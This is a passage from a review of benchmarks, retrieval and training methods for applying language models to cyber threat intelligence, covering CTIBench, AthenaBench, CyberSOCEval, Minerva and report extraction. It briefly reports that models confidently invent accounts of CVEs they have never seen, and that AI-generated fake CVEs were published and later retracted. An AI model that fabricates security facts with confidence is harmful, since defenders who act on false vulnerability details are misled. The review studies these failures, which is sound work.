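OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so even the two right-hand columns are somewhat out of date. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5 on techniques and threat actors, but this may not reflect a real decline, because the two teams used different settings and graders. GPT-5 had also written the scenarios, which Alam and colleagues concede may have given it a modest advantage.

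Models recall threat knowledge well. The best ones miss fewer than one in ten of AthenaBench's quiz questions, and on the older CTIBench quiz Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84%, compared with 71% for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. Models have also become much better at choosing the technique that matches a described behaviour, though Sonnet still got about one in five wrong. They are weakest on mitigations and threat actors.

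Scores on root-cause mapping have hardly improved. On the same 1,000 CTIBench items, GPT-4 Turbo scored 72% in 2024, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74% and 75% in 2026. RedSage, an 8-billion-parameter model that Suryanto and colleagues trained on security text, scored 76%. If a model that small does as well as the commercial ones, missing knowledge probably does not explain all of the remaining errors. Some of them probably stem from the answer key, and RedSage may just have learned the NVD's labelling habits.

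Comparisons between papers need care because the scoring software can affect scores more than the model does. CTIBench's released script excludes replies it cannot parse. It could parse only two of the replies that Google's Gemma 4 gave to the 1,000 root-cause questions. Both were correct, so the script reported a score of 100%. When Berriche and colleagues counted the unparseable replies as wrong, the score fell to 0.2%. When they used a standard prompt and had another language model extract the answers, the score was 71%.

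### Several defensible labels and one answer key

In one AthenaBench scenario, an attacker with administrator access stops a server's security software, adds a folder to its list of exclusions and changes registry values so that Windows records fewer events. The answer key lists Impair Defenses (T1562). Modify Registry (T1112) also fairly describes the registry changes, but the prompt asks for a single technique. A model that answers T1112 scores zero, the same as if it had chosen an unrelated technique such as phishing.

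Overlaps like this come from how the catalogues are organised. Some ATT&CK techniques describe what an attacker achieves and others describe how, so one action can fit two techniques. CWE is a hierarchy, so an analyst could file the AutoGPT flaw under command injection (CWE-77) or under the narrower category for operating-system commands (CWE-78). AthenaBench keeps only vulnerabilities to which the NVD assigns exactly one CWE. This gives each question a single reference answer, but a second analyst might still have chosen a different category.

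The mitigation task has the same problem. In one scenario, an intruder plugs a small remote-control device into an office computer. GPT-5 recommended dividing the network so that nobody could reach the device from outside. The answer key lists only "Limit Hardware Installation", which GPT-5 found once it could search the web, although a sensible company might do both.

Exact-match scoring is harshest when the answer is a set. Berriche and colleagues rescored CTIBench's technique task, giving a point only when a model listed every correct technique and no others. Under this rule, the Janicab answer above would drop from 0.75 to zero. GPT-5.4 scored 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7%. These scores are far below GPT-4 Turbo's F1 of 0.64, but most of the difference could come from the rule. The task has 397 labels for 60 descriptions, an average of 6.6 each. A model that got each of seven labels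 right 65% of the time, independently, would get all seven right about 5% of the time (0.65⁷).

A near miss can matter more when a program acts on the label than when an analyst reads it. An analyst who reads T1112 instead of T1562 will probably look at the same server and find the disabled security software, but a program that isolates servers only when the label is T1562 will leave that server connected.

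Some answer keys are wrong. Berriche and colleagues searched eight security benchmarks for questions on which most models disagreed with the key, and used a program to check 998 of them against authoritative sources. The program confirmed 238 errors in the keys. In 653 cases the key was right and most models were wrong, so a vote among models can't replace checking the sources.

### Contamination and items dated after the cutoff

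A model may answer a test question correctly from memory if its training text included the question with its answer, or the page the question came from. Researchers call this training-set contamination. CTIBench has been public since June 2024, and the NVD's website shows each vulnerability's description next to its official labels.

Comparing a model's scores on older and newer test items can help show whether it has memorised answers. A model whose training ended in December 2023 cannot have memorised the label for a vulnerability from March 2024. If it does much better on older items than on newer ones, memorisation is probably raising its score on the older ones.

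Alam and colleagues made this comparison on three of their tasks. In root-cause mapping, four of the five models did slightly worse on vulnerabilities from 2021 than on those from 2024, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. The technique results were mixed, with GPT-4 Turbo's F1 falling from 0.65 before its cutoff to 0.62 after, and Gemini 1.5's rising from 0.44 to 0.53. Only threat-actor attribution suggested memorisation, with GPT-4 Turbo falling from 58% (18 of 31 reports) to 42% (8 of 19), but with so few reports, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

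AthenaBench has the date check built in, because its 2025 vulnerabilities are newer than the training data of the models that Alam and colleagues tested. GPT-5's 72% on root causes is therefore good evidence that it can apply its knowledge to a new record. However, the new records are often very similar to old ones. One sample item describes a WordPress plugin open to cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a command. Apart from the plugin's name and a few details, the description could have come from any year in the past decade. Success on such items is weak evidence of how a model would handle a new kind of attack.

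The date filter is also looser for techniques than for vulnerabilities. AthenaBench accepts any technique that MITRE created *or modified* between January 2024 and July 2025, so one that has been in the catalogue for years can qualify after a small edit. A model may therefore have encountered the technique many times in training, even though the scenario is new.

New test items also become less useful for detecting contamination as models' knowledge cutoffs advance. GPT-6 Astra's knowledge runs to April 2026, so the whole 2025 window predates its cutoff. Testing that model for contamination would require newer vulnerabilities, which are easy to collect from the live sources.

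### Invented and outdated identifiers

CTIBench and AthenaBench score an invented technique number the same as a real but incorrect one. If the correct answer is T1562, a model scores zero for either the real technique T1112 or the made-up T1999. Neither benchmark reports how many wrong answers were numbers that do not exist or that MITRE had retired. A program could easily count both by comparing each answer with the version of ATT&CK current on a given date. CTIBench would be poorly suited to this test because its prompt includes the full list of technique numbers, which makes invented ones less likely.

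A benchmark's answer key can also be outdated. Most of CTIBench's quiz questions come from MITRE's 2024 pages. If the key to one of them is the tactic Defense Evasion, a model that has learned about the April 2026 change will be marked wrong for giving the current answer.

*HalluCVE*, a 2026 benchmark from Thailand, looks for fabrication in what models write about CVEs. It uses 1,000 records from 2022 to 2026, so that some vulnerabilities fall before the models' cutoffs and others after. Four signals then serve as evidence of fabrication:

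- Entailment: does the reference text logically support what the model wrote?
- Lexical alignment: do the facts in the two texts match at the level of words?
- Self-reflection: does a language model acting as judge find the answer false?
- Divergence: do different models give conflicting accounts of the same CVE?

Each signal can be wrong, and combining several helps only where their mistakes differ. A true detail can fail the entailment check if the official record omits it, and a judge model may make the same mistake it is supposed to catch. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that an answer is correct. In CTIBench's quiz, GPT-4 Turbo's errors had a correlation of 0.52 with Gemini 1.5's and 0.55 with Llama 3 70B's, so large models often get the same questions wrong.

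*HalluCVE* tested five models, which its abstract calls "state-of-the-art" but does not name. Their average scores on a Hallucination Index ranged from 0.48 to 0.82, which is hard to convert into the share of their statements that were false. When asked about CVEs from after their training cutoff, models made up an account in up to 100% of cases, often with high confidence. The only information in a CVE number is roughly when somebody reserved it, so a model that has never seen the record can only decline to answer or guess.

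A stricter test mixes real CVE numbers with fake ones, as *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (Nugroho, Shimari and colleagues, 2025) did with ChatGPT. A model that fluently describes every number it is given will also describe the fake ones, and a grader can mark those descriptions wrong without judging their content.

Looking up a CVE number in the official catalogue, the usual defence, can fail because the catalogue itself can be wrong for a few days. According to ThreatCluster's *AI-Generated Fake CVEs Mislead SQLite Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), six CVEs published on July 27, 2026 described nonexistent flaws in the database program SQLite and took four days to be retracted.

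### CyberSOCEval: questions with the evidence attached

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a project of Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests models with questions about material they are given to read. For 609 questions, the model gets the log of a malicious program that the researchers ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer for watching malware. Another 588 questions concern 45 threat intelligence reports. Meta's Llama models drafted most of the questions, and security experts checked and edited every one.

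Several options can be right, and a model scores only if it selects all of them and no others. If the key is A, C and F, a model that answers A and C gets zero. The researchers also calculate a Jaccard score, which *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) defines as the size of the overlap between the selected and correct sets divided by the size of their union. In this example, the Jaccard score is two-thirds. Six options allow 63 possible answers, so a random guess has a 1.6% chance of scoring under the strict rule.

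The researchers tested models from five companies, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, before GPT-5 and Claude 4 came out. The models answered 23–34% of the malware questions correctly. On the threat reports, they scored 43–53% when given the pages as images and five to ten percentage points higher when given the text. The malware scores include a correction that Deason and colleagues made in October 2025, after a team at Microsoft found a bug in the test.

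Reasoning models had less of an advantage over other models than they have in mathematics or programming. Deason and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained them much on security analysis. The length of the sandbox logs does not seem to have been the obstacle, because shortening them barely changed the scores. Length does limit some smaller models, however. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* reports no malware results because its models had trained on at most 8,000 tokens at a time, and a full log can take 128,000. A firm that must keep its data on its own machines may face the same limit.

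The malware scores are far below the roughly 90% that models get on quizzes, but the gap overstates the difference in difficulty because each quiz question has only one right option. The researchers offer the scores as a way to compare models and advise against reading them as forecasts of accuracy in a real SOC.

### From examination scores to detection

Tests best measure the knowledge behind a judgement. A model that scores 93% on AthenaBench's quiz can probably explain what T1190 means, and one that picks the right technique for four out of five scenarios could draft ATT&CK labels for an analyst to check. A very low score is a reason to consider another model, unless the scoring software caused it.

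The scores are less useful for finding a model with a particular strength. Berriche and colleagues analysed results from 23 tasks and found that a single factor explained 95% of the variation. Models that did well on one task usually did well on the others, so most of the tasks were measuring much the same thing.

Detection also requires finding the evidence, which these questions already supply. AthenaBench's scenarios state that an attacker stopped the security software. In the SharePoint case, the analyst had to search the SIEM and recognise three lines among everything else the server did that night. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) similarly objects that GPT wrote most of AthenaBench's mitigation scenarios, in technical language that does not suit a first responder. The first report of an incident may be as vague as "the shared drive is acting strangely".

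A more serious problem is that these tests include almost no benign cases. Every AthenaBench technique scenario describes an attack, and every CyberSOCEval log comes from malware, so a model that assumed everything was an attack would not lose points. Without benign cases, nobody can calculate the false-positive rate, which is especially important when attacks are rare.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) comes closer to the daily work of threat researchers. Models decide which articles matter, follow up leads and draft a report, and security experts supply the reference answers. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from this work that benchmark performance does not show that a model is ready for operational use. But even CyberThreat-Eval starts from 488 existing articles, while a detector has to start from the network's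 own records.

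## Experiments on correcting knowledge errors

A model can give the wrong ATT&CK label because it doesn't know the right technique, or because it knows the technique but misjudges the evidence. Giving the model MITRE's page on the technique should fix the first kind of error but may not help with the second. Researchers have tried to correct both kinds by checking whether irrelevant details affect the answer, retrieving documents, and training the model further.

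### Three types of failure

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose and seven security-specialised models on CTIBench, three other benchmarks and public threat databases. They sorted the failures into three types.

- **Spurious correlation:** the model treats things that appear together as connected. Microsoft's monthly bulletins list many flaws at once. Given a report about one of them, PrintNightmare, GPT-5 concluded that the attackers had exploited the others too.
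- **Contradictory knowledge:** the sources disagree. After the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, some advisories said that the patches solved the problem, while others warned that web shells survived patching. A Qwen model came away falsely reassured.
- **Constrained generalisation:** familiar patterns don't fit a new threat. In the 2023 attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit, a model expected an ordinary ransomware case with one victim. It missed the knock-on damage to organisations such as the BBC.

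In the general-purpose models, these failures affected 20%, 36% and 34% of all test cases respectively, and one case could show several. The rates depend on how the researchers classified the failures. Four models, including GPT-5, voted on the type of each failure, and people reviewed fewer than 2% of the cases at that step. Each subtype's share of the failures was within 2.5 percentage points of its share in human annotations, but individual failures could still have been misclassified.

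Meng and colleagues then tried what they call a causal intervention, in which they change details that should not affect the answer, such as the report's date or the victim's industry, and ask the question again. The consistency score is the share of altered versions that produce the original answer. If a model names the original group in three of five versions, the score is 0.6. They treat an answer as unreliable if its score is below a chosen threshold. The method can also correct an answer by taking a weighted vote across the versions.

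Each failure type is meant to have its own set of edits, so that the edit that changes the answer identifies the type, but the sets overlap. The paper gives a changed date as an example of a test for contradictory knowledge, but also recommends it for detecting spurious correlations. A changed answer therefore shows that the model is unstable but not why, and a model that is consistently wrong will pass the check. The gains also varied. GPT-5's F1 for extracting techniques rose only from 0.75 to 0.78, while Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, improved from 0.46 to 0.57 at spotting evidence planted to mislead investigators.

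The targeted remedies separate the causes better, because Meng and colleagues tested retrieval and reasoning instructions apart. The retrieval remedies include preferring recent documents and grouping sources that agree. The reasoning remedies tell the model, for instance, to quote the evidence for each claim. This table gives the share of all cases with each failure in general-purpose models, for the five commonest subtypes:

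| Failure | Type | No remedy | Retrieval only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental detail sways the answer | Spurious correlation | 13.6% | 10.5% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
| Old evidence contradicts new | Contradictory knowledge | 17.5% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 2.6% |
| Reports conflict | Contradictory knowledge | 25.4% | 6.8% | 14.6% | 4.2% |
| Unfamiliar region, language or group | Generalisation | 22.7% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
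| New kind of threat | Generalisation | 22.3% | 19.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |

Better documents helped most with contradictions, while reasoning instructions helped more with spurious correlations and generalisation failures. Across all fifteen subtypes, the combined remedies removed about 76% of spurious correlations, 80% of contradictions and 64% of generalisation failures. But several of the instructions tell the model to abstain when evidence is thin, so some of this reduction may come from the model declining to answer. That is safer than a wrong label, but the analyst still has to do the work.

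### Retrieval across five sources

*CTIConnect* measures retrieval more directly, with 1,860 expert-checked questions. The models can search CVE, CWE, ATT&CK, CAPEC (MITRE's catalogue of common attack patterns) and 321 threat reports. Some questions require linking entries in two databases, such as a CVE and the CWE behind it. Others require identifying the techniques or weaknesses a report describes, or combining several reports.

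In plain retrieval, software converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the model the passages closest to the question, typically five. This works poorly when sources describe the same behaviour in different words. A report might say that an intruder "harvested credentials from memory", while ATT&CK's title for that behaviour is "LSASS Memory". For questions about report passages, the correct entry ranked 6.5th on average, just outside the five passages the model typically receives.

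The benchmark's developers therefore built a tailored method for each group of questions. For report passages, the model splits the text into single actions, restates each in the catalogue's vocabulary and searches for each separately. The averages below cover ten models from 2024 and 2025, on 691 of the questions:

| Questions | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Tailored retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
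| Linking two databases | 4.5% | 65% | 97% |
| Labelling report passages | 49% | 54% | 59% |
| Combining several reports | not tested | 48% | 55% |
| *Techniques in reports, GPT-5 only* | 83% | 74% | 90% |
| *Techniques in reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro only* | 63% | 56% | 57% |

The large gain in the first row comes mostly from looking up links that the official records already contain. The 4.5% starting point is also a doubtful measure of models' knowledge. Without retrieval, GPT-5 matched CVEs to CWEs correctly 15% of the time here but 72% of the time on AthenaBench, and a difference that large probably comes from how the questions were worded or scored.

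The last two rows show that retrieved text can mislead a model. GPT-5 did worse with plain retrieval than from memory, because it could copy a wrong ATT&CK entry from its input into its list of answers. With tailored retrieval, GPT-5 did better than from memory, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still did best with no documents.

Models can answer incorrectly even when retrieval returns the correct evidence. In 100 selected cases, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 of 89% with the correct evidence, while two much smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-4, had 61%. When retrieval returned the wrong evidence, F1 fell to 42% for GPT-5 and 18% for Llama 3 8B.

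How well newer models perform still depends on the search method. *CortexCTI* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reran 150 of the questions with GPT-5.4, which scored 0.71 with plain retrieval and 0.82 with the tailored methods. The paper's own search tools, which let an agent follow the official links between records, reached 0.84. On the technique questions, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better searching ordinary files than using those tools.

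Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, found that models often named the right technique but gave it the wrong number, or gave the right number with the wrong name. They asked seven models that run on a company's own machines to label 347 simulated attacks, with five guesses each. Adding a list of only ATT&CK numbers and names raised the share of attacks with a correct guess by 6.4 points on average, while retrieving descriptions of the techniques instead raised it by 5.5 points. For these models, much of the fixable error was therefore probably in the numbering. The best of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, still missed a third of the techniques with retrieval.

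### The right page and the wrong technique

An invented example shows how an error can survive retrieval. A report on an intrusion contains this sentence:

> The intruder ran Mimikatz on the server and took the password hashes of its local accounts from the registry.

Mimikatz is a well-known tool for stealing passwords, and a hash is a scrambled form of a password. The search returns two ATT&CK pages. LSASS Memory (T1003.001) covers stealing credentials from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins, and Security Account Manager (T1003.002) covers stealing them from the database of local accounts, which Windows keeps in the registry. The model outputs T1003.001 with the explanation that "Mimikatz extracts credentials from LSASS memory".

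The explanation is true of Mimikatz in general but not of this case, because the sentence describes hashes taken from the registry. The model had the correct page but chose the technique it associates with the tool's name, which is a spurious correlation as Meng and colleagues use the term. Confusion between neighbouring techniques is common. Of the 63 wrong technique labels from GPT-5.4 mini that Cheng and colleagues examined, 35% were siblings of the right technique and 19% were its parent or child.

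*CTIConnect* ignores the digits after the dot, so it would mark the answer correct. The difference would matter to a response team, because theft from the local database exposes the server's own accounts, while theft from LSASS memory can expose the accounts of anyone who has logged in to the server, including an administrator of the whole network.

A few repeat questions can locate the error:

| Change | If the answer becomes correct, the likely problem was |
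|---|---|
| Ask without the pages, then with them | Missing knowledge, which the pages supplied |
| Add the correct page where the search had left it out | A failed search |
| Keep both pages but replace "Mimikatz" with "a tool" | Wrong inference from the tool's name |
| Keep both pages and ask which words in the report fit each one | Wrong inference from evidence the model had overlooked |

In this example, only the last two changes could help, because the model already had the right page. Each version needs several runs, since a model's answer can also change by chance. The categories also overlap. A model that has never learned that Mimikatz can read the registry lacks a fact, which makes the wrong inference more likely.

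### A reward built from taxonomy labels

If the problem is inference, more documents won't solve it, but training might. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the high-reward ones more likely. A person normally has to judge the answers, but *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) uses a program instead, because many threat intelligence tasks end in a standard label.

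The training set has 32,000 examples across 16 tasks, such as matching a CVE to its CWE or a detection rule to an ATT&CK technique. A program extracts the model's final answer, standardizes it and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. A single label must match exactly, though an ATT&CK answer that is right only at the technique level can earn partial credit. For a set of labels, the reward depends on the overlap with the correct set, and for CVSS it depends on the distance from the official score.

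The underlying training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares eight answers to the same question:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training shifts the model towards the right answers. If all eight score 0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens often with obscure labels. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails all eight attempts 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

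Minerva's addition, MinervaRL, handles these hard questions by showing the model the answer and having it write a short justification. Filters discard poor justifications, and the model then trains on the rest, paired with the original question without the revealed answer. This can teach the model a label it would almost never have guessed. It also trains the model on reasons written to fit a known answer, which is a questionable way to teach it to weigh evidence. The justifications did seem to help, though. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, averaged 60.2% over 12 tests with them and 57.8% when the extra training used bare answers.

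MinervaRL raised the average score of four small open models by 15.8 points over the untrained versions and by 4.3 points over GRPO alone. The gains were concentrated in tests that resemble the training tasks. Llama's average rose by 24.6 points on the four tests that match those tasks and by 5.1 points on the other eight. The researchers trained each model only once, and they chose which saved version to evaluate partly by using questions that also appear in the final tests.

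This kind of reward also trains the model to agree with the answer key, even where the key is wrong or out of date. Minerva's labels come from catalogues as they stood in January 2026, before the April 2026 changes to ATT&CK.

### Security-specialised models

*Minerva* is one of several attempts to specialize a small model in security. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) distinguishes three methods, which developers can combine: continuing pre-training on security text, tuning on security questions and answers, and reinforcement learning. Ovadia and colleagues found that their extra training on security material also gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point.

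Alam and colleagues compared their models with two specialists built from Llama 3.1 8B by training on security text and instructions, Llama-Primus and Foundation-Sec-8B:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama-Primus | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama with GRPO | Llama with MinervaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AthenaBench quiz | 68% | 77% | 77% | 72% | 74% |
| CVE to CWE | 48% | 56% | 61% | 66% | 69% |
| CVSS, converted | 76% | 73% | 66% | 83% | 88% |
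| One ATT&CK technique | 17% | 34% | 39% | 32% | 48% |
| Mitigations (F1) | 7% | 8% | 15% | 31% | 42% |
| Detection rule to technique | 14% | 27% | 34% | 32% | 41% |
| Average of all 12 tests | 49% | 50% | 52% | 56% | 60% |

The two text-trained specialists scored highest on the quiz but below MinervaRL on every task in the table that applies the knowledge. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), from a different team, shows much the same pattern within a single model. Adding reinforcement learning to Foundation-Sec raised its CTIBench quiz score by only 0.7 points, but its score for extracting techniques rose from 39% to 49%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to improve how well a model uses its knowledge more than how much it knows.

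A small model can become competitive on a narrow task. MinervaRL scored 42% on mitigations, about level with the 41% that GPT-5.4 scored in Berriche and colleagues' test, although the two teams used different settings. GPT-5.4 was still well ahead on ATT&CK techniques, at 66%.

In Meng and colleagues' tests, specialist models reasoned from memorised patterns in 18% of cases, compared with 3% for general-purpose models, and had trouble with new kinds of threat in 28% of cases, compared with 22%. The specialist models made fewer errors from outdated evidence. Most of them were much smaller than GPT-5, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of specialised training from that of size.

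Without any added documents, the specialist model Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning found the right technique for 49% of the attacks in Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, compared with 35% for the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024. Qwen3.5 9B, a general-purpose model from February 2026 that is close to the specialist in size, reached 43%. Adding a list of technique numbers and names to the prompt raised Qwen's score to 51%, so a company with a recent small model could outperform the unaided specialist by adding such a list.

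## Extracting facts from full threat reports

Most of the tests so far gave a model a question, a sentence or a paragraph. A published threat report runs to thousands of words, many of them about something other than the attack in the title. The writer may compare the attackers with another group or list vulnerabilities they exploited years earlier. Before a company can act on the report, someone has to pick out who attacked, when the campaign began, how the attackers got in and which vulnerabilities they used.

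*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on extracting facts from full threat reports: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. The 350 reports in the test average 3,009 words, with the longest at 21,569, and cover campaigns by 86 threat groups between 2008 and 2020. Earlier studies had reported precision of 0.83 to 0.89, but on passages of only 18 to 106 words.

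The study tests extraction and recall separately. For extraction, the model reads a report and fills in a form. For recall, it gets a group's name and description, but no report, and has to complete the group's profile from its pre-training knowledge.

### Extraction from a supplied report

The form has fields for the threat group, the campaign (the group plus its starting date), the CVE numbers of the exploited vulnerabilities and the attack vector. "Attack vector" here means how the attackers got in, such as through a phishing link, not the CVSS metric of the same name. The prompt lists the permitted attack vectors, so the model only has to choose among them.

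Without worked examples, the models named the right group in 87–89% of reports. Recall for campaigns was lower, at 0.72 to 0.77, which implies that when the models named the right group, they still got the date wrong about one time in six. Recall for CVEs was 0.87 to 0.90, but about three in ten of the CVEs the models listed were wrong. For attack vectors, recall was 0.74 to 0.83 and precision was 0.53 to 0.68. Mezzi and colleagues suspect that background material causes many of these errors, because a report on one campaign often mentions other groups and older attacks.

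They then tried two remedies. Few-shot prompting adds a few worked examples to the prompt, and fine-tuning trains the model further on solved cases. The researchers took examples and training cases from 70% of the reports and kept the other 30%, about 105 reports, for testing. Each cell below gives the F1 score with no examples, with few-shot prompting and after fine-tuning, in that order:

| Fact | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
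|---|---|---|---|
| Threat group | 0.87 / 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.89 / 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.82 / 0.68 |
| Campaign | 0.72 / 0.72 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.74 / 0.69 / 0.58 |
| CVEs | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.85 / 0.70 |
| Attack vector | 0.62 / 0.56 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.74 / 0.87 | 0.74 / 0.75 / 0.67 |

Few-shot prompting raised the CVE score of all three models. Fine-tuning made most scores worse, but it raised Gemini's F1 on attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87, the largest gain in the table. The researchers' conclusion that the remedies don't seem to help is therefore too broad. Attack vectors come from a short fixed list, and about 245 labeled reports are probably enough to teach a model how the answer key uses that list. Dates and CVE numbers differ in nearly every report, so there is less to learn. Fine-tuning also made Gemini more selective about CVEs, raising its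 precision from 0.69 to 0.81 but lowering its recall from 0.90 to 0.63.

Small differences in the table mean little because there are only about 105 test reports. GPT-4o's drop from 0.87 to 0.84 on threat groups, for example, amounts to three reports. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 have identical precision, recall and F1 for every fact, in both the extraction task and the recall task. Scores for two companies' models are unlikely to match that closely, so one set may be a copy of the other. The evidence that fine-tuning does harm is therefore strongest for Gemini, whose scores don't duplicate another model's.

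The study also does not isolate the effect of length. It compares its results on full reports with other researchers' results on short passages, which involved different models, facts and answer keys. When extracting the group's name from full reports, the three models had a precision of 0.87 to 0.89, about as high as any result in the earlier work. Comparing scores for short and long reports from the same collection would be a better test.

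### Recall of a group's profile

Without a report to read, the models had a recall of only 0.06–0.17 for the CVEs that a group had exploited. They found over half of the attack vectors, but most of the vectors they named were wrong. They were better on broad facts, getting 70–78% of countries and 72–85% of goals (such as espionage) right.

Gemini and Mistral probably know more about the types of group than their 2% accuracy suggests. Mezzi and colleagues interpret that score as an almost complete lack of knowledge, but a random choice among the three types (criminal, nation-state actor and spy) would be right about a third of the time. A model that scores 2% is almost certainly using the labels differently from the answer key, for instance by calling a government's espionage team a nation-state actor where the key has "spy". A few worked examples raised Gemini to 54% and Mistral to 36%, which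 fits that explanation. The scores are based on about 25 groups, so each group shifts a score by about four percentage points.

An analyst who wants to know which flaws a group has exploited should therefore give the model a report, at least with models of this generation. Deciding which of the extracted facts to trust is the more practical problem.

### Calibration on ten predictions

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. This matters because new reports don't come with correct answers to check the model against. A company might automatically store every fact with a confidence above 0.8 and send the rest to an analyst, which is safe only if the model is right roughly as often as its confidence implies.

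Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed on predictions grouped by confidence. It is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and the share of its predictions that were right, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over individual predictions, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zero is the best possible value for both.

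Suppose that a model extracts ten CVEs:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

ECE = (5/10 × 0.3) + (5/10 × 0.2) = 0.25

Brier score = (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 3.05 ÷ 10 ≈ 0.31

The two confident mistakes account for more than half of the Brier score, because squaring punishes them heavily.

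Suppose the model had instead given all ten answers a confidence of 0.5. Since five are right, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.25. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help decide which CVEs to check. A low ECE is useful only if the confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones.

Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, because the other two services did not reveal the probability of each token. They multiplied the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, so five tokens at 0.95 each would give a confidence of 0.77. These are the results for extraction, again with no examples, with few-shot prompting and after fine-tuning, in that order:

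| Fact | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat group | 0.16 / 0.17 / 0.25 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.23 |
| Campaign | 0.25 / 0.26 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.28 / 0.48 |
| CVEs | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.18 | 0.32 / 0.37 / 0.21 |
| Attack vector | 0.13 / 0.19 / 0.27 | 0.46 / 0.49 / 0.58 |

When GPT-4o was given no examples, three of its four Brier scores were above 0.25, so its confidence scores were less accurate than assigning 0.5 to every answer. In this setting, attack vectors had the lowest ECE of the four but the highest Brier score, which shows why both measures are useful.

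Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions. Few-shot prompting raised GPT-4o's F1 on CVEs from 0.76 to 0.82 but made its ECE worse, from 0.28 to 0.35. Fine-tuning lowered the F1 to 0.70 and improved the ECE to 0.18. A team that tunes a model to improve its accuracy therefore has to measure its calibration again.

The researchers call the model overconfident, which is plausible, but ECE and the Brier score don't measure the direction of the error, so an underconfident model could get the same scores. It is also unclear what counted as a right answer. On recalled attack vectors, the fine-tuned GPT-4o had a precision of 1.00, meaning every vector it gave was correct, and a Brier score of 1.00, the worst possible. Both scores are possible if the calibration analysis treated an incomplete list as wrong. The same rule may have inflated the errors for CVEs and attack vectors in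 the table, since a report can have several of each.

### The same question asked again

A model can give different answers to the same question. Mezzi and colleagues warn that a company might ask twice and patch a different vulnerability each time. To measure this inconsistency, they ran the few-shot and fine-tuned versions ten times on the same inputs. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to zero. They then used the ten scores to calculate an interval for the average score.

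The researchers report that the widest interval for extraction was 0.02, although one in their table is 0.03. For recall, the widest was 0.06, for the CVEs that Gemini attributed to groups. They describe the models as inconsistent based on this evidence.

The intervals are weak evidence for or against consistency because they describe average scores. Suppose a model names the right group in 87 of 100 reports on Monday and in 87 again on Tuesday. If five reports went from right to wrong and five others from wrong to right, ten answers changed, but the score stayed the same and the interval would have no width. A shift of 0.02 could come from just two reports out of 100. An analyst needs to know the share of reports for which all ten runs gave the same answer, which can't be calculated from average scores.

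Later studies of averages have the same limit. In *CTI2TTP*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract ATT&CK techniques from 50 full reports three times, and the average F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on the method.

SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph* describes a test of individual answers. The security company ran five models repeatedly on reports with 343 indicators of compromise, which are traces such as an attacker's network address or the hash of a malicious file (a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents). The models, all released in 2025, were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1. For each indicator, they also filled in details such as whether the attackers owned the server or had hijacked it.

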